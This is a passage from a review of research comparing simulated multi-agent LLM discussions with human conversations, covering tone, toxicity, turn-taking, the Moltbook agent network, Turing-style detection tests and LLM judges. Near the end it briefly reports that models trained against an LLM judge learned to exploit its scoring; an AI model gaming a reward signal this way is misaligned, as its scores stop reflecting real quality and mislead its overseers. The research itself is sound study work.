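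Strangers making small talk have little reason to quarrel, so the people in these collections were probably more pleasant than most groups with something at stake. A comparison with real committee meetings or family arguments might show an even bigger gap in tone. However, the comparison probably exaggerates how much longer agents stay on a topic, because each agent's prompt repeated the topic at every turn, whereas people in PersonaChat had no set topic and were supposed to mention several unrelated facts about their characters.

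Message length could also affect the results. VADER's usual overall score adds up the values of the emotional words in a message and scales the total to between −1 and 1. A message with three friendly words therefore scores higher than one with a single friendly word, even if it is three times as long. If people wrote shorter messages than the agents' two or three sentences, as people in chats often do, some of the gap in positivity comes from length. The very small p-values don't rule this out, because with 178,824 messages from agents and 319,816 from people, even a trivial difference would be statistically significant.

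The lack of human groups matters most for the claims about group size. Bian and colleagues ran one model, Llama 3.1 8B, in chatrooms of up to 32 agents. Similarity between consecutive messages fell as groups grew from two to four agents and then rose, and the tone became steadily more positive in groups of more than five. They compare the large groups to an echo chamber. But the largest groups had up to 150 messages, compared with 30 in the small ones. Since messages in the small groups became more alike over time, longer conversations could explain part of the effect. Without human chats of the same sizes, it is also unclear whether people would have behaved differently.

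These problems are unlikely to explain all the differences between agents and people in two-person chats, because the differences are consistent across models. But the differences do not show that alignment training is the cause. Bian and colleagues tested no base models. They found that raters tend to prefer more positive replies, but they describe their evidence about the causes as correlational.

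### Repetition in other settings

The choice of comparison can affect whether agents look more repetitive than people. *The Failure Happens Before the Drift* (Atif, Saha and Choudhury, 2026) simulated 3,895 two-person discussions of 15 topics, such as remote work and the retirement age, with agents modelled on respondents to the World Values Survey. The agents ran on GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Flash and the small open model Gemma-4-E4B. The study compared their discussions with OUMdials, a collection of human conversations about similar social questions.

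Different conversations on the same topic were about as similar in content for GPT-4o as for people, with similarity above 0.75 in both cases. Gemma's were more varied, at 0.63. Similarity among each speaker's own conversations on a topic averaged about 0.58 for people and was higher for all three models, with GPT-4o the highest. So a person seems to discuss the same subject quite differently with different partners, while an agent repeats much of the same material. The simulation may encourage this repetition, because the program summarises an agent's earlier discussions and adds the summary to its later prompts.

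In a third comparison, between all speakers regardless of topic, people looked the most alike, with an average of 0.73 against less than 0.6 for every model. That result is hard to interpret because Atif and colleagues divided the 15 topics among five occupational groups, so a simulated student and a simulated farmer never discussed the same question.

The choice of model can also matter more than the personas. Tsirmpas, Androutsopoulos and Pavlopoulos (2026), in *Designing Synthetic Discussion Generation Systems*, measured how much the messages in a discussion overlap by finding the longest sequence of words that each pair of messages shares in the same order. A discussion's diversity is 1 minus the average overlap. They compared the distributions of diversity scores in simulated and human discussions using Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is 0 when two distributions are identical and 1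 when they have nothing in common. Adding demographic personas to the prompts brought all six open models slightly closer to the human discussions. The divergence fell from 0.395 to 0.356 for the largest Llama model and from 0.152 to 0.100 for the larger Qwen model. Qwen without personas was still much closer to the human discussions than Llama with them.

Only one of these comparisons uses human groups of more than two people. *Personas in Groups* measured creativity and cohesion in the text of 985 human games of Dungeons & Dragons, in which players improvise an adventure together. It then had agents play seven games, each with the same characters, opening scenario and turn order as a particular human game. The simulated games had five to seven players and ran for between 69 and 502 turns. They showed less creativity and more cohesion than human games, and simple persona prompts did not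 remove the difference. *Comparing Collective Behavior of LLM and Human Groups* describes the same seven games, so the two papers are not independent evidence. The human sample is large, but seven simulated games are too few to estimate reliably how agents play. Players of this game also usually cooperate, so it is a poor test of how agents handle conflict.

### An argument over a basketball jersey

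In *Evaluating Behavioral Alignment in Conflict Dialogue*, Kwon, Shrestha and colleagues (2025) put agents into a deliberately unpleasant situation. They used 248 disputes from KODIS, a collection of disputes role-played by people. A buyer has ordered a Kobe Bryant jersey for a sick nephew and believes the seller sent the wrong one. Each side has posted a nasty review of the other. They have to settle whether there will be a refund, which reviews will come down, and who will apologise.

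The researchers simulated 250 such disputes with each of four models. They gave each agent a personality profile of 15 adjectives and drew the profiles so that the mix of personalities resembled that of the human participants. This rules out the simplest explanation for a difference between agents and humans, that the agents had been told to be nicer. However, the simulated disputes do not correspond to particular human ones.

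| Disputes between | Average anger | Ended with someone walking away | Average rounds | Strategy gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 0.286 | 13% | 5.5 | – |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.469 | 22% | 6.6 | 0.103 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 0.472 | 18% | 8.3 | 0.125 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.498 | 53% | 11.6 | 0.102 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.653 | 0% | 7.3 | 0.018 |

All four models expressed more anger than people did. A classifier gave each message an anger score, and the table shows the average over a dispute. The models' figures are calculated from the gaps that Kwon and colleagues report. Some human disputes stayed calm and others turned furious, while the simulated ones tended to follow similar courses. GPT-4.1 came closest to people in both the amount of anger and how it rose and fell.

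The strategy gap compares how people and models argue in a dispute, such as by discussing what each side needs, appealing to rules and fairness, or using threats and accusations. Kwon and colleagues used Jensen–Shannon divergence to measure how much the mix of these moves differs between one human dispute and another, and the average was 0.127. They then measured the average divergence between simulated and human disputes. The gap is the difference between the two averages, and it was much smaller for Claude than for the other models.

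The agents matched people more closely on language. People in a conversation tend to adopt each other's wording, and the human disputes scored 0.311 on a measure of this habit. GPT-4.1 differed from that score by only 0.004, and Gemini, the worst model, by 0.014. So the agents in these disputes echoed their partners about as much as people do, unlike the agents in the casual chats.

The anger results need caution because the classifier may confuse complaints with hostility. In one Claude dispute, the seller wrote that it understood the buyer's concern, complained that the buyer's review was "severely damaging my business reputation", and offered to remove its own review in return for an apology. The classifier scored this courteous message 0.90 for anger. The script calls for grievances, and an agent that restates its grievance in every message will score high for anger even if it does so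 politely. Kwon and colleagues also prompted agents to push harder on the issues that mattered most to their characters.

The outcomes of the disputes do not depend on the classifier, and they differ sharply between models. Claude's agents scored highest for anger but never walked away, while more than half of the Gemini disputes broke down, four times the human rate. Either model would therefore be a poor substitute for people in research on why negotiations fail.

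### Electing a leader

Groups can also be unfair without open conflict. Qian, Tsai and colleagues (2025), in *To Mask or to Mirror*, asked whether models reproduce such unfairness or correct it. They put 748 people into 187 groups of four for a survival exercise called Lost at Sea. After a discussion, each person rated their own willingness to lead from 0 to 10. The two most willing became candidates, and the group elected one of them. The leader's score on a survival task determined the group's reward. Everyone also did the task alone, so the researchers knew who would have been the best leader.

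In 88 of the groups, participants could see one another's names, pronouns and chosen avatars. These groups elected men 65 per cent of the time, although men did no better on the task. On average, the elected leader scored 14.5 per cent lower than the group's best member, partly because some of the best members did not put themselves forward and partly because groups passed over others who did. The other 99 groups, in which participants appeared as animals such as "Bear" and "Cat", elected men 55 per cent of the time and were less likely to pass over the best candidate.

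Qian and colleagues then created an agent for each person and had it read the human group's discussion before nominating itself and voting. They did not have the agents hold their own discussions, because in early trials those discussions went in directions that human discussions never did. The experiment therefore tests how agents judge a human conversation rather than how they take part in one.

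When the agents knew everyone's identity, Gemini 2.5 Flash chose the same leader as the human group 46 per cent of the time, compared with 25 per cent by chance. It also reproduced the shortfall in leader quality. GPT-4.1 mini also matched the human choice more often than chance, and Qian and colleagues call both models "mirrors". They call Claude Haiku 3.5 a "mask" because it seldom matched the human choice, and its elected leaders scored only 2 per cent below the best member. They conclude that Claude used identity information to compensate for bias. When the agents saw only animal names, 73 per cent of the leaders elected by Claude's groups were men.

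Both labels are less accurate than they seem. When identities were visible, GPT's groups often elected the same individuals as human groups did, but they elected men exactly half the time and so did not reproduce the overall human preference for men. Claude's shortfall may be small because its agents are too similar. In 93 per cent of its groups, at least one man and one person who was not a man tied for the best score on the task, compared with 36 per cent of human groups. If most members are equally good, almost any choice of leader is close to the best one. A group can therefore look fair in this experiment because its agents are nearly interchangeable. Similarly, Shao's reasoning-mode agents agreed without communicating because each had solved the card puzzle.

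### Agents that overshoot

Political arguments on social media provide the clearest cases of agents being harsher than people. In *Generative Exaggeration in LLM Social Agents*, Nudo, Pandolfo and colleagues (2025) built agents to imitate 1,186 people who had posted on X about the 2024 American presidential election. Each agent replied to a post that the real person had also replied to, so the study compares single replies, not whole discussions. One set of agents was given only how far the person leaned towards the Democrats or the Republicans, while the other was given the person's username, profile and 30 past posts. The researchers tested a small and a large model each from Google (Gemini and Gemma), Mistral and DeepSeek.

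Agents that knew only a political leaning were polite, much as language models are usually expected to be. They wrote very few toxic replies, as scored by Google's Perspective API, a standard program for detecting abusive comments. About 5 per cent of people's replies were toxic. When agents could see their person's posts, toxicity rose in every model family, and Google's models wrote toxic replies more often than people did.

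Nudo and colleagues also ranked each reply by toxicity against the 30 posts in its prompt. If agents reproduced a person's range evenly, about half of their replies would be more toxic than the person's median post. In most cases the replies fell mainly above the median, and those from the Google models often matched or exceeded the person's most toxic post. Most models were therefore typically ruder than the people they imitated, but only the Google models also produced plainly abusive replies more often than people did.

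This comparison is weakened by the possibility that people are ruder when they reply to a political post than they are in their posts overall. A fair test would also rank each person's real reply against the same 30 posts. The agents also exaggerated people's use of hashtags and emojis. Only about 4 per cent of the human posts contained a hashtag and 13 per cent an emoji, while nearly half of Mistral's replies contained hashtags or emojis. DeepSeek used the rainbow emoji almost 20 times as often as people did. The prompt limited agents to 100 characters, which may have encouraged slogans, but that limit hardly explains DeepSeek's use of the rainbow emoji.

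This treatment affected moderate people most. When DeepSeek played users classed as neutral, 71 per cent of its replies were neutral if it was given only their leaning, but 13 per cent if it was given their posts. The researchers classified users by an average, so some of these users had probably written partisan posts for both sides. Even so, Atif and colleagues found a similar loss in a different kind of simulation, where 19.8 per cent of the GPT-4o agents started with assigned values in the middle of both scales but only 13.0 per cent were still there at the end. For the other two models, the figure fell to about 7 per cent. A language model made these judgements and agreed only moderately with human annotators, so the exact percentages are uncertain. Both results still count against the idea that aligned agents drift towards bland moderation whatever their role.

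### Too polite, or too bound to the prompt?

Alignment training may give agents a pleasant default that a prompt can override, which would reconcile these cases. An agent told little about its character would stay pleasant, while an agent given a grievance or a page of angry posts would treat the anger as an instruction and express it more consistently than a person would. Kwon and colleagues found the same consistency in the simulated disputes, where anger was higher and varied less than in human disputes. On this account, politeness and exaggerated anger both come from a model following its instructions too closely. This remains a hypothesis because none of these studies compared aligned models with base models.

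The best evidence on what is missing from the agents' discussions comes from discussions with trolls. Tsirmpas and colleagues ran group discussions in which each participant had a 30 per cent chance of being a troll, instructed to provoke the others. The other agents did not know who the trolls were. The trolls became hostile, so the models were capable of hostility. But the other agents mostly ignored them and did not become more toxic themselves, however many trolls took part.

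Some people also ignore trolls, as online communities often advise, but it would be strange for everyone in a heated discussion to do so every time. Human quarrels spread because an insult changes how the next person feels and speaks. Each agent in this experiment could play an angry or a calm person, but nothing in the discussion turned a calm agent into an angry one.

Tsirmpas and colleagues tried to supply this reaction by telling the ordinary participants to respond to hostile messages. Toxicity then spread and increased with the number of trolls. It also rose in discussions without trolls, so the instruction made agents more hostile in general as well as more responsive to provocation. For four of the six models, the instruction also made the variety of messages less like that of human discussions. Correcting for politeness in this way may produce the right amount of hostility on average,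 but the hostility may appear in discussions where people would have had nothing to quarrel about.

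## Who speaks, who stays silent and how threads grow

An agent in a simulated discussion can speak only when the program gives it a turn, whereas people choose when to speak, and some never do. The rule for choosing speakers therefore shapes a simulated discussion from the start. Moltbook, a social network where AI agents write the posts and comments, offers some evidence of what agents do when no researcher assigns the turns.

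### Choosing the next speaker

The simplest rule is fixed rotation. Everyone gets the same number of turns, so nobody can dominate the discussion or drop out of it. Rotation also separates questions from answers. If the first of five agents asks the fifth a question, three others speak before the fifth can reply. Choosing at random among the other four agents is not much better, since the fifth would speak next only a quarter of the time. Random choice can let some agents speak more than others by chance, but *AI Tour Meeting* (2026), a framework for simulating groups that plan a trip, has an option that prevents this by giving each agent one turn per cycle.

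The same framework can let the current speaker choose the next one, or leave the choice to a facilitator. Questions can then reach the right agent, but an agent that nobody picks cannot break in. Other simulations use a separate model to select speakers. In *12 Angry AI Agents* (2026), which simulates the jury from the film *12 Angry Men*, the selector also follows a rule that guarantees Juror 8, the dissenter, chances to speak. On a real jury, a lone dissenter may get few chances or may stop trying, so the rule may partly explain any dissent that survives in the simulation.

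*Proactive Conversational Agents with Inner Thoughts* (2025) explains why a selector cannot fully reproduce human turn-taking. It draws on an account of conversation by Harvey Sacks and colleagues, in which the current speaker may pick the next one, for instance by asking "What about you, Alice?" If the speaker picks nobody, anyone may start talking, and if nobody does, the speaker may carry on. Models predict the next speaker well when the current speaker has picked someone, but poorly when people choose themselves, because the same remark could prompt any of several people to speak, depending on motives that don't appear in the transcript.

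In *Think-Before-Speak*, Peng (2026) criticizes most simulations for treating what agents say as a direct product of the turn-taking procedure. Peng instead divides time into short intervals and separates each agent's private evaluation of the discussion from what it says in public, so an agent can react without speaking.

A simpler remedy is to let agents skip their turn. They can then stay silent, but they still can't interrupt, because each agent finishes its message before the next one starts. They also can't have side conversations if every message goes into one shared transcript. Two agents can't complain privately about a third, or agree on a position before presenting it to the group.

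### Silence in the card puzzle

In Shao's replay of the Wason card puzzle, agents could pass in every round, but only 0.2 per cent of them never posted, compared with 20.1 per cent of the human participants. Making all agents pass more often would be a poor fix. If each agent decided independently in each of four rounds, it would have to pass about 67 per cent of the time for a fifth of agents to stay silent throughout, and the remaining agents would then post far too rarely. In human groups, some people probably stay out altogether while others talk freely.

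Disagreements can last longer when people stay silent, because nobody can argue against a view they haven't heard. Shao's agents, by contrast, stated their current selection whenever they posted, so the others could challenge it on nearly every turn. Only 34.6 per cent of agents in chat mode and 17.1 per cent in reasoning mode kept their initial selection. By the second round, 26.7 per cent of the chat-mode groups and 76.0 per cent of the reasoning-mode groups had already reached a shared selection.

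Shao suggests that the excess consensus may be partly due to how rarely the agents stayed silent, but did not test this by making some of them stay silent. This cannot be the whole explanation, because a gap remained even in the groups where every person spoke. Silence can also hide agreement, because someone who silently adopts the majority's answer is still recorded as a dissenter.

### A social network written by agents

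Moltbook launched in late January 2026 as a close copy of the discussion site Reddit. Agents post in topic-based communities called submolts, vote posts up or down, and reply to posts and comments. *Social Simulacra in the Wild* (Goyal, Pal and colleagues, 2026) describes how people take part. An owner registers an agent by pointing it at a public file of instructions. The agent then checks the site on a schedule and posts, comments and votes without the owner approving each action. The owner controls the agent mainly through a prompt or persona file, which typically sets out the agent's identity, interests and style.

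This gives owners plenty of scope to steer their agents. An owner could tell an agent to promote a cryptocurrency or to muse about consciousness, and researchers would see only the resulting posts. *Collective Behavior of AI Agents* (De Marzo, Marin and Garcia, 2026) cites an investigation by the security firm Wiz, which found that about 17,000 people controlled the 1.5 million registered agents and that the site had no way to check whether an agent was acting on its own. Goyal and colleagues cite other research suggesting that only a minority of the active agents are autonomous. Researchers also generally don't know which model an agent runs on, so they cannot use Moltbook data to separate the effects of alignment training from those of an owner's instructions.

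About 185,000 agents posted or commented between January and October 2026, or 12 per cent of registered accounts. Owners could register accounts in bulk with automated scripts, and many of the other 88 per cent probably never ran, so they are not comparable to the people who stayed silent in the card puzzle. The number of agents active each week peaked at about 124,000 during the launch and then fell by more than 90 per cent.

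### Wide threads and few exchanges

On Moltbook, as on Reddit, comments form a tree. A comment directly under a post has depth 1, a reply to it has depth 2, and so on. Holtz (2026), in *The Anatomy of the Moltbook Social Graph*, analysed 115,031 comments from the site's first three and a half days and found a mean depth of 1.07. Nearly 95 per cent of posts received at least one comment, but only 6.5 per cent of comments received a reply. Much of this early material was spam. Exact duplicates made up 34.1 per cent of all messages, and some of the most common advertised a cryptocurrency. Adverts give other agents little to discuss, so the figures partly reflect how owners were using the site.

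De Marzo and colleagues studied the first eight months and found a median maximum depth of 3 among discussions with at least 25 comments. The two studies measured different things, so this does not show that conversations became deeper after the launch. For example, if 23 of 25 comments answer the post, one answers another comment, and the last answers that reply, the maximum depth is 3 but the mean is 1.12.

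Larger discussions on Moltbook are wider but hardly any deeper. De Marzo and colleagues estimate that depth grows with the number of comments to the power 0.1, while width, the largest number of comments at any single depth, grows with the power 1.1. By these estimates, a discussion with ten times as many comments is about 12.6 times as wide but only 1.26 times as deep. Very few Moltbook discussions went deeper than 7 levels. Holtz cites earlier research in which Reddit threads commonly reached depths of 10 or more once a conversation developed. Human threads also vary a lot in shape, and on both sites wider threads tend to be shallower than others of the same size.

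Eziz (2026) found in *Fast Response or Silence* that 9.6 per cent of agents' comments in Moltbook's first week received a direct reply, compared with 36.2 per cent of comments in a sample of Reddit threads from about the same time. Most replies on Moltbook came quickly, with half arriving within 4.55 seconds and 98 per cent within five minutes.

The Reddit sample came from six communities about programming, data and AI, while 85 per cent of the Moltbook comments came from casual or general communities. Matching the topics more closely would widen the gap, because only 1.7 per cent of comments in Moltbook's technical communities received a reply. Eziz also tried to match individual threads across the two sites, but the 813 resulting pairs had only 22 replies on the Moltbook side, too few for a reliable comparison.

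Low reply rates may have more to do with the software around the agents than with the models. Eziz notes that the way the site ranks posts, limits posting or schedules agents could produce the same pattern. *AI-human hybrid conversations* (Chakraborty, You and Banerjee, 2026) suggests that scheduling matters a great deal. In its experiment, 221 students discussed Thanksgiving on a site resembling Reddit. In threads without agents, 63 per cent of the students who posted received no reply. In the other threads, the software let an agent respond after every two human comments, and agents replied to between 67 and 71 per cent of the students. So agents can be more responsive than people if a program prompts them often enough.

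Two-way exchanges were also rare on Moltbook. Holtz drew a link from each agent to every agent it had replied to, and found that 19.7 per cent of the links were reciprocated. The figure on some human social networks is 30 to 70 per cent, though what counts as a link differs between networks. Eziz reports that only 1.0 per cent of pairs replied to each other. Part of the difference between the two Moltbook figures arises because Holtz counted links and Eziz counted pairs of agents. Counted by pairs, Holtz's data give about 11 per cent. Holtz also included replies anywhere on the site, whereas Eziz required both replies to be in the same thread.

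### Busy agents and similar communities

*Weaker Coherence, Weaker Reciprocity* (Di Ciocco, Díaz Celauro et al., 2026) compared Moltbook's first six months with six months of Reddit in 2008, just after Reddit began to let users create their own communities. It measured how much post titles differed using cosine distance (1 minus cosine similarity). Moltbook's communities were more uniform internally, with titles generally closer to their community's average than on Reddit. They were also less distinct from one another, with an average distance between communities of 0.615, compared with 0.662 on Reddit. Moltbook communities also strayed further from the topics in their names, and this mismatch increased over time.

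Comparing Moltbook with early Reddit makes the two sites similar in age but little else. Reddit was gaining users in 2008, while Moltbook was losing active agents, and the people on Reddit had different events to discuss. The measure also covers only titles, so it shows that agents started similar discussions, but not that those discussions developed in the same way.

Goyal and colleagues found a simpler explanation for why the communities resemble one another, which is that many agents post in more than one of them. They compared five Moltbook communities with Reddit communities of the same names, including philosophy, technology and offmychest, where people share personal troubles. A program guessed the community from the text correctly 60.3 per cent of the time for Moltbook and 74.1 per cent for Reddit. In the Moltbook sample, 33.8 per cent of the agents had posted in more than one of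 the five communities, compared with 0.5 per cent of the Reddit users. When the researchers kept only authors who had posted in a single community, accuracy rose to 80.2 per cent for Moltbook, above Reddit's 73.5 per cent. The same overlap could explain part of what Di Ciocco and colleagues found.

Participation was also far more unequal on Moltbook than on Reddit. Goyal and colleagues measured it with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 if everyone contributes equally and close to 1 if one author writes nearly everything. The coefficient was 0.84 for Moltbook and 0.47 for Reddit. The busiest agent wrote 4,219 posts and comments in two weeks, while the busiest Reddit user wrote 216. The agent's output is more likely to reflect a posting schedule set by its owner than a talkative personality. In a simulation with fixed rotation, participation is too equal, with a Gini coefficient close to 0 by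 design.

### The same posts with people and with agents

Chakraborty and colleagues also ran a simulation that allows a closer comparison with people. They took 120 Reddit threads from before ChatGPT's release and had agents running on GPT-5.2 write 15 comments in reply to each original post. Some agents had no persona, while others had an age group, a gender, and a writing style with five sample comments by real users. They then collected 485 Moltbook threads on roughly similar subjects. The table gives the averages.

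| | People on Reddit | Agents without personas | Persona agents | Moltbook |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toxicity | 0.108 | 0.028 | 0.035 | 0.013 |
| Positive tone | 0.14 | 0.29 | 0.22 | 0.34 |
| Words per comment | 34 | 79 | 36 | 68 |
| Similarity between comments | 0.225 | 0.541 | 0.458 | 0.321 |

The persona agents' toxicity score was only a third of the human one. Neither topic nor length explains the gap, because the agents and the people responded to the same posts in comments of about the same length. Personas brought comment length close to the human average but barely changed toxicity. Showing the agents more of the human discussion also had little effect, as persona agents that had read 25 human comments scored only 0.012 higher than those that had read none, while the average gap between persona agents and people was 0.073. Nudo and colleagues, by contrast, found that agents became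 much more toxic after seeing 30 posts by the person they were imitating. Five comments that illustrate a general writing style may be too weak a signal, or examples may be less likely to make the newer model toxic.

Moltbook's even lower toxicity is harder to interpret because the site does not require agents to imitate people. An agent that chats politely about its memory or its owner's server is not failing at a human role. The Moltbook threads also responded to different posts, and they often turned to AI even in communities about entertainment or relationships. They show how these agents write under their owners' instructions, not how well the same models could imitate people.

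Moltbook's high score for positive tone also need not mean that agents were especially warm. Goyal and colleagues found that the share of words expressing positive emotion was 19 per cent smaller in Moltbook comments than in Reddit comments, while the share of negative words was 55 per cent smaller. Chakraborty and colleagues measured tone with VADER, which is sensitive to message length, so the high score could come from long comments with few negative words.

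Comments on Moltbook were more varied than those of the persona agents, though still less varied than people's. This may be because Moltbook's agents run on many models and choose which threads to join, whereas a single model wrote every comment in the simulation. The simulation also required one agent to comment in each of the 15 rounds, even if it had nothing new to add. A person on Reddit can choose not to comment, so forced turns may account for some of the repetition.

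## How people and language models judge simulated discussions

Counting silences, replies or changes of mind is only useful with human data from the same kind of discussion, which many researchers do not have. An easier check is to ask a person or another language model whether the transcript looks real. *AI Agents Alone Are Not (Yet) Sufficient for Social Simulation* (2026) criticises researchers for treating fluency and a consistent style as evidence that agents behave like people. A simulation can produce convincing transcripts even if its groups agree far too often.

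### Picking out the human conversation

In 1950 Alan Turing proposed testing whether a machine could pass for a person in a written conversation. Bouleimen, De Marzo and colleagues (2025) extended the idea to groups in *The Collective Turing Test*. They took 14 Reddit posts, on subjects such as feta, Windows 12 and the afterlife, and up to 16 comments on each. GPT-4o or Llama 3 70B wrote a replacement for every comment, of about the same length and in the same place in the thread. Participants saw the real and simulated threads side by side, with identical usernames and profile pictures, and had to choose the human one.

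The 203 participants who passed the attention checks made 1,205 choices between two conversations and got 39 per cent of them wrong. The error rate was 34 per cent for GPT-4o and 44 per cent for Llama. Bouleimen and colleagues suggest that Llama's training data probably included more social media and that GPT-4o is more polished because OpenAI optimised it as a commercial chatbot, but they did not test either explanation. They also point out that 39 per cent exceeds the 30 per cent error rate traditionally needed to pass a Turing test. However, guessing would give an error rate of 50 per cent, so participants could tell real conversations from simulated ones to some extent.

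The researchers made the models' job easier by copying the shape of each human thread, so the models did not have to decide who would speak, whom they would answer or when the conversation would end. The researchers also prompted them to include typos and to avoid reassurance and explicit agreement. Even so, about a fifth of the most successful participants said that the AI users lacked personality or agreed too much. About 14 per cent of this group mentioned the length of the comments, although the researchers had matched the lengths. The simulated comments may have had less content in the same number of words, as Bouleimen and colleagues suggest, or people may be poor at explaining how they chose.

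### Live conversations with newer agents

GPT-4o and Llama 3 70B date from 2024 and are now well behind the best models. In two newer experiments, people talked with the agents instead of reading finished threads, and the results were very different.

Di Maio, Guidi and colleagues (2026), in *Book your room in the Turing Hotel!*, put 17 people and 19 agents into chatrooms of four for three minutes at a time. Afterwards everyone, including the agents, tried to identify the humans. People were right 72 per cent of the time and agents 47 per cent, mainly because agents often mistook other agents for humans. The paper describes the scoring in two different ways, so the comparison between people and agents is more informative than either number. The agents ran on small models and were easy to spot. They posted about 3.5 times as many messages as people, and their messages were more than three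 times as long as the human average of 5.3 words.

*Socially fluent AI decouples conversational signals from source identity in online interaction* (Yan, Jin and colleagues, 2026) reports a much larger experiment, in which 786 people worked on a task in groups of three, some of which included one or two agents. The program limited how often agents could post, and the prompts specified casual language with occasional imperfections. After ten minutes of discussion, people labelled 31.7 per cent of their AI teammates and 27.6 per cent of their human teammates as AI, which was statistically no better than guessing.

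However, a simple statistical model given measurements from the same conversations identified the agent in 95.3 per cent of the groups with two people and one agent. Its accuracy was about the same without the data on response times. The agents used fewer function words, such as articles and prepositions, than the people did, and their tone was more positive. The simulated speech therefore differed systematically from human speech in ways the people in the conversations did not notice.

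The participants in this experiment did not know until after the discussion that any of their teammates might be AI, whereas the guests in the Turing Hotel were looking for agents. This difference and the quality of the agents may explain part of the gap in results. Prompts matter too. UC San Diego's *AI can seem more human than real humans* reports that people judged GPT-4.5 to be human 73 per cent of the time when its prompt gave it a suitable persona, and far less often without one. Those were one-to-one chats, but they show that a pass rate depends on the prompt and the audience as much as on the model.

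### Language models as judges

Human readers are slow and expensive, so researchers often ask a language model to judge the transcripts instead. In *Simple Agents, Biased Judges*, Samanta, Shohan and colleagues (2026) tested whether such judges share people's preferences. Six models wrote conversations on ten topics, such as planning a heist or the future of space exploration. Each conversation had three participants and 12 turns, and the prompt limited every message to about 20 words. Eight graduate students compared pairs of conversations for naturalness, engagingness and overall quality, and could call a tie. GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B also judged the conversations, seeing each pair in both orders.

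The analysis covers 319 comparisons. Six models and ten topics allow only 150 different pairings, so some pairs were probably judged more than once.

Samanta and colleagues measured agreement with Cohen's *kappa*, which corrects for the agreement that two judges would reach by chance:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. People called a tie in about 21 per cent of comparisons, while GPT-5.2 never did. If people otherwise chose the left and right conversations equally often, 39.5 per cent each, and GPT-5.2 split its choices evenly, the two would agree by chance 39.5 per cent of the time (2 × 0.395 × 0.5). They agreed 47.3 per cent of the time, which gives a kappa of 0.078/0.605, or about 0.13, compared with the reported 0.14.

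The three model judges agreed with each other far more than with people. Kappa averaged 0.68 between models, but was only 0.11 to 0.18 between each model and people. Between people, it was 0.29.

Some of the gap between people and models comes from ties. A judge that never calls a tie cannot agree with people on the 21 per cent of comparisons that they call ties, so under the same assumptions its kappa could not exceed about 0.65. When people did choose a winner, GPT-5.2 chose the same one roughly 60 per cent of the time, only slightly better than a coin toss.

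The agreement between people is also low. With these tie rates, a kappa of 0.29 means two people gave the same verdict only about 54 per cent of the time. Samanta and colleagues argue that the gap between 0.29 and the models' scores rules out ambiguity in the task as the explanation. The gap does suggest that the models use different criteria, but the low agreement between people also means that they have no firm shared standard for which of two simulated chats is better.

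The table shows how often each model's conversations won on overall preference, in per cent.

| Conversations written by | People | Llama 3.3 as judge | Gemini 3 Flash as judge | GPT-5.2 as judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 44 | 86 | 96 | 100 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 46 | 40 | 84 | 70 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 44 | 66 | 58 | 40 |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 46 | 52 | 12 | 42 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 36 | 38 | 36 | 28 |
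| Qwen 3 30B | 18 | 18 | 14 | 20 |

GPT-5.2 preferred GPT-5.1's conversations in all 50 comparisons that included them, whereas people preferred them 44 per cent of the time. Ties exaggerate this difference because they count as a win for neither side. If each tie counted as half a win, the human figure would be about 55 per cent, still far below 100. Favouritism towards its own model family cannot fully explain GPT-5.2's preference, since the Llama and Gemini judges also ranked GPT-5.1 first. Qwen's conversations won least often with people and with the Llama and GPT-5.2 judges, while Gemini ranked them just above GPT-OSS's.

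### What the judges reward

To find out what the judges liked about GPT-5.1, Samanta and colleagues put one GPT-5.1 agent in a group with two Llama 3.3 agents. This might have made the group less appealing if judges valued a coherent conversation among similar speakers. On all ten topics, GPT-5.2 and Gemini both preferred the mixed group to an all-Llama group and an all-GPT group to the mixed one, so their preference rose with GPT-5.1's share of the conversation. People showed no such pattern, choosing the mixed group 37.5 per cent of the time against the all-Llama group's 33.3 per cent, and splitting evenly between the mixed and all-GPT groups. However, these figures seem to rest on fewer than 25 judgements per comparison.

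The researchers then shuffled the messages in GPT-5.1's conversations, so that replies no longer followed the remarks they answered. Both judges still preferred each of the ten shuffled conversations to an intact one by Qwen. Writing style therefore mattered more to these judges than whether messages answered one another. The judges may still have given some weight to order, since Qwen's conversations seldom won with either judge and the researchers did not compare shuffled GPT-5.1 conversations with intact GPT-5.1 conversations.

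Message length seems to be part of the assistant style of writing. Across the six models, average message length accounted for 51 to 94 per cent of the variation in win rates, depending on the judge, even though judges were prompted not to be swayed by length. Six models are too few to separate length from other features of that style, such as formality.

A researcher who used these judges to choose between simulations would choose three GPT-5.1 agents, all writing full, engaging messages in much the same voice. The judges would mark down a group in which one person rambles, another answers in three words and a third barely takes part, although real groups are often like that. Adding more judges would not help much if they all had the same preferences. This is an inference from the judges' preferences about style, because Samanta and colleagues did not measure how varied the conversations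 were. They also had no conversations written by people, so the study tests whether models share human preferences, but not whether people or models can recognise a faithful simulation.

Training a model to get high scores from such a judge is riskier still. In *Learning to Simulate Human Dialogue* (2026), models trained this way learned to exploit the judge's scoring. Even the ratings from the strongest judge tested, Claude Opus 4.5, had correlations of only about 0.35 with human ratings of a message's intention and style.

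Judges agree much more on narrow questions, such as whether an agent interrupted someone, than on whether a conversation feels natural. *MSI-Bench* (2026), a test of voice assistants in conversations with several speakers, had a model check specific pass-or-fail criteria. The model's kappa with people was 0.63, higher than the 0.56 between people, but the annotators could see the evidence the model cited, which may have influenced them. *MP-Bench* (2026) reports a similar kappa of 0.65 between a model and the majority of three annotators on whether a voice agent had behaved appropriately in a group discussion.

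Current models may also be better judges than those that Samanta and colleagues tested. According to *Frontier models need only one text* (2026), the best ones, such as GPT-6.1 Sol, can usually identify whether a person or an AI wrote a single text. That would make them useful for catching an unnatural style, but it would not show how often a human group would have reached agreement.

### Why one transcript is not enough

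Even a perfect judge could not tell from one transcript that a simulation reaches consensus too often. In Shao's replay of the card puzzle, 51.1 per cent of the human groups in which everyone spoke ended in full consensus, compared with 95.6 per cent of the reasoning-mode replays. One simulated discussion that ends in full consensus is not suspicious, since about half of the human groups ended the same way. But if the groups are independent, ten out of ten discussions would end in consensus about 64 per cent of the time with the simulation (0.956¹⁰) and only about once in 800 times with people (0.511¹⁰).

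Running more simulations gives a more precise estimate of how often the agents agree, but that rate is still wrong. As Shao points out, averaging removes random noise but not a bias that always points the same way.

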